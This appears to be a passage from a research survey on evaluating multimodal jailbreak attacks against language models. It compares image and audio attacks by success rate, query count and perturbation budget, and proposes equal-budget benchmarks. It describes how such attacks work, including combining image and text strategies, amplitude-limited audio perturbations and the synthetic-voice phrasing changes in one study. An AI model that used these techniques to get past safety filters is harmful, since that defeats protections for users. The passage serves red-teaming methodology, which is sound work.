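| GPT-5, HACA | 97.71% | 1.90 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5, Ideator | 64.57% | 3.82 | 6.01 |
| GPT-5, HADES | 34.43% | 5.64 | 8.50 |

HACA's advantage grows under this assumption, so the reported averages probably understate it. These averages count only queries to the target, but HACA also uses language models to choose strategies and write prompts, and an image generator to make the pictures. The fixed attacks in the same comparison, such as FigStep, may have had only one try.

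Zhao and colleagues also ran a two-by-two test on GPT-5 with 50 requests about illegal activities. The success rate was 8% for the plain request, 24% with image strategies only, 94% with text strategies only and 100% with both. Adding images to the text strategies therefore made only three more requests succeed, but it also reduced the average number of queries from 2.42 to 1.90.

### Budgets for sound

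A digital recording is a series of numbers, usually on a scale from −1 to 1, so an attack on sound can have an amplitude limit much like the L∞ limit for images. The same amplitude is easier to hear under quiet speech than under loud speech. The signal-to-noise ratio allows for this by comparing the two in decibels:

20 × log₁₀(speech amplitude / perturbation amplitude)

If speech has a typical amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation of amplitude 0.01 gives a speech-to-perturbation ratio of 20 decibels. A perturbation of 0.2 is stronger than the speech and gives a ratio of −6 decibels. Duration needs its own limit because an attack that adds five seconds of sound controls more samples than one that adds half a second.

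Recent studies use very different perturbation limits. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) uses ε = 1 in at least one setting, which allows almost any sound, since most values in a speech recording are close to zero. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) examines an attack on Qwen2-Audio at ε = 0.01. Attacks made at 0.005 and 0.02 didn't work reliably when the researchers restarted the model, so a curve through the three budgets would have meant little. In a check of 50 answers, a second judge put the success rate at 64%, compared with 76% from the main judge.

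*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) comes closer to a success-versus-distortion curve by testing one attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B at budgets of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Success ranged from 82.6% to 91.3% with Llama Guard as the judge, and from 65.2% to 87.0% with StrongREJECT. All four percentages are consistent with a test set of 23 requests. If that was the size, the Llama Guard range is a difference of only two requests. The attack was already strong at the smallest budget, so testing budgets below 0.2 would probably be more informative.

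The same study measures intelligibility with STOI, a score whose best value is 1. Scores stayed above 0.59, and listeners recognised the harmless message every time. Either the search left much of its limit unused, or its ε isn't on the scale used in the example above.

Some studies limit something other than amplitude. *GRM* (2026) plots success and transcription errors against the share of sound frequencies that the attack may change, and finds that changing all of them isn't always necessary. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), a benchmark, uses seven kinds of change to timing, frequency and background sound, and requires them to preserve the meaning. Amplitude limits don't suit timing changes, because speeding up a recording by 5% alters nearly every value in it, even though a listener may barely notice.

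Giving two attacks the same amplitude limit is useful, but it can also miss the main difference between them. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) keeps the budget and number of search steps of an older attack, AdvWave, but changes the tone and phrasing a synthetic voice uses to deliver the request, which an amplitude limit doesn't measure. On JailbreakBench, this raised the success rate against GPT-4o Realtime from 87.0% to 96.3%.

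*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests attacks and defences on ten models with 100 harmful requests and includes a no-attack baseline. Two of its attacks are audio versions of Best-of-N. In the one that alters the signal, many successful recordings had some settings left unchanged, even after many attempts. The researchers conclude that some successes came from the clean or lightly modified request, so repeatedly sampling responses to the unmodified request would be an important control here too.

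None of these results compares two audio attacks over the same range of distortion.

### What multimodal benchmarks standardise

Multimodal benchmarks mainly standardise the requests and the scoring. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) compares them by modality, size and scope. It lists JailBreakV-28K with 28,000 items and MM-SafetyBench with 5,040, but has no column for attack budgets. With a fixed collection like these, a tester can easily allow one answer per item. This equalises the number of calls to the target model during the test, but not the work that went into making each item.

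*OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) puts attacks, defences and a three-part safety score on one platform. This removes differences in code and judging, but attacks can still run with unequal limits. He et al. likewise point out that standard datasets and judges do not ensure equal limits, and note that many evaluations keep each method's original search settings.

The clearest example of an equal limit is *MT-JailBench*, in which Zhang and colleagues gave every text attack the same limit of ten exchanges. A multimodal benchmark could instead give every attack the same number of calls to the target model, since calls can be counted whether the attack uses a photograph, a cipher or a recording. It could then report ε, added tokens and sound amplitude separately for the attacks that use them.
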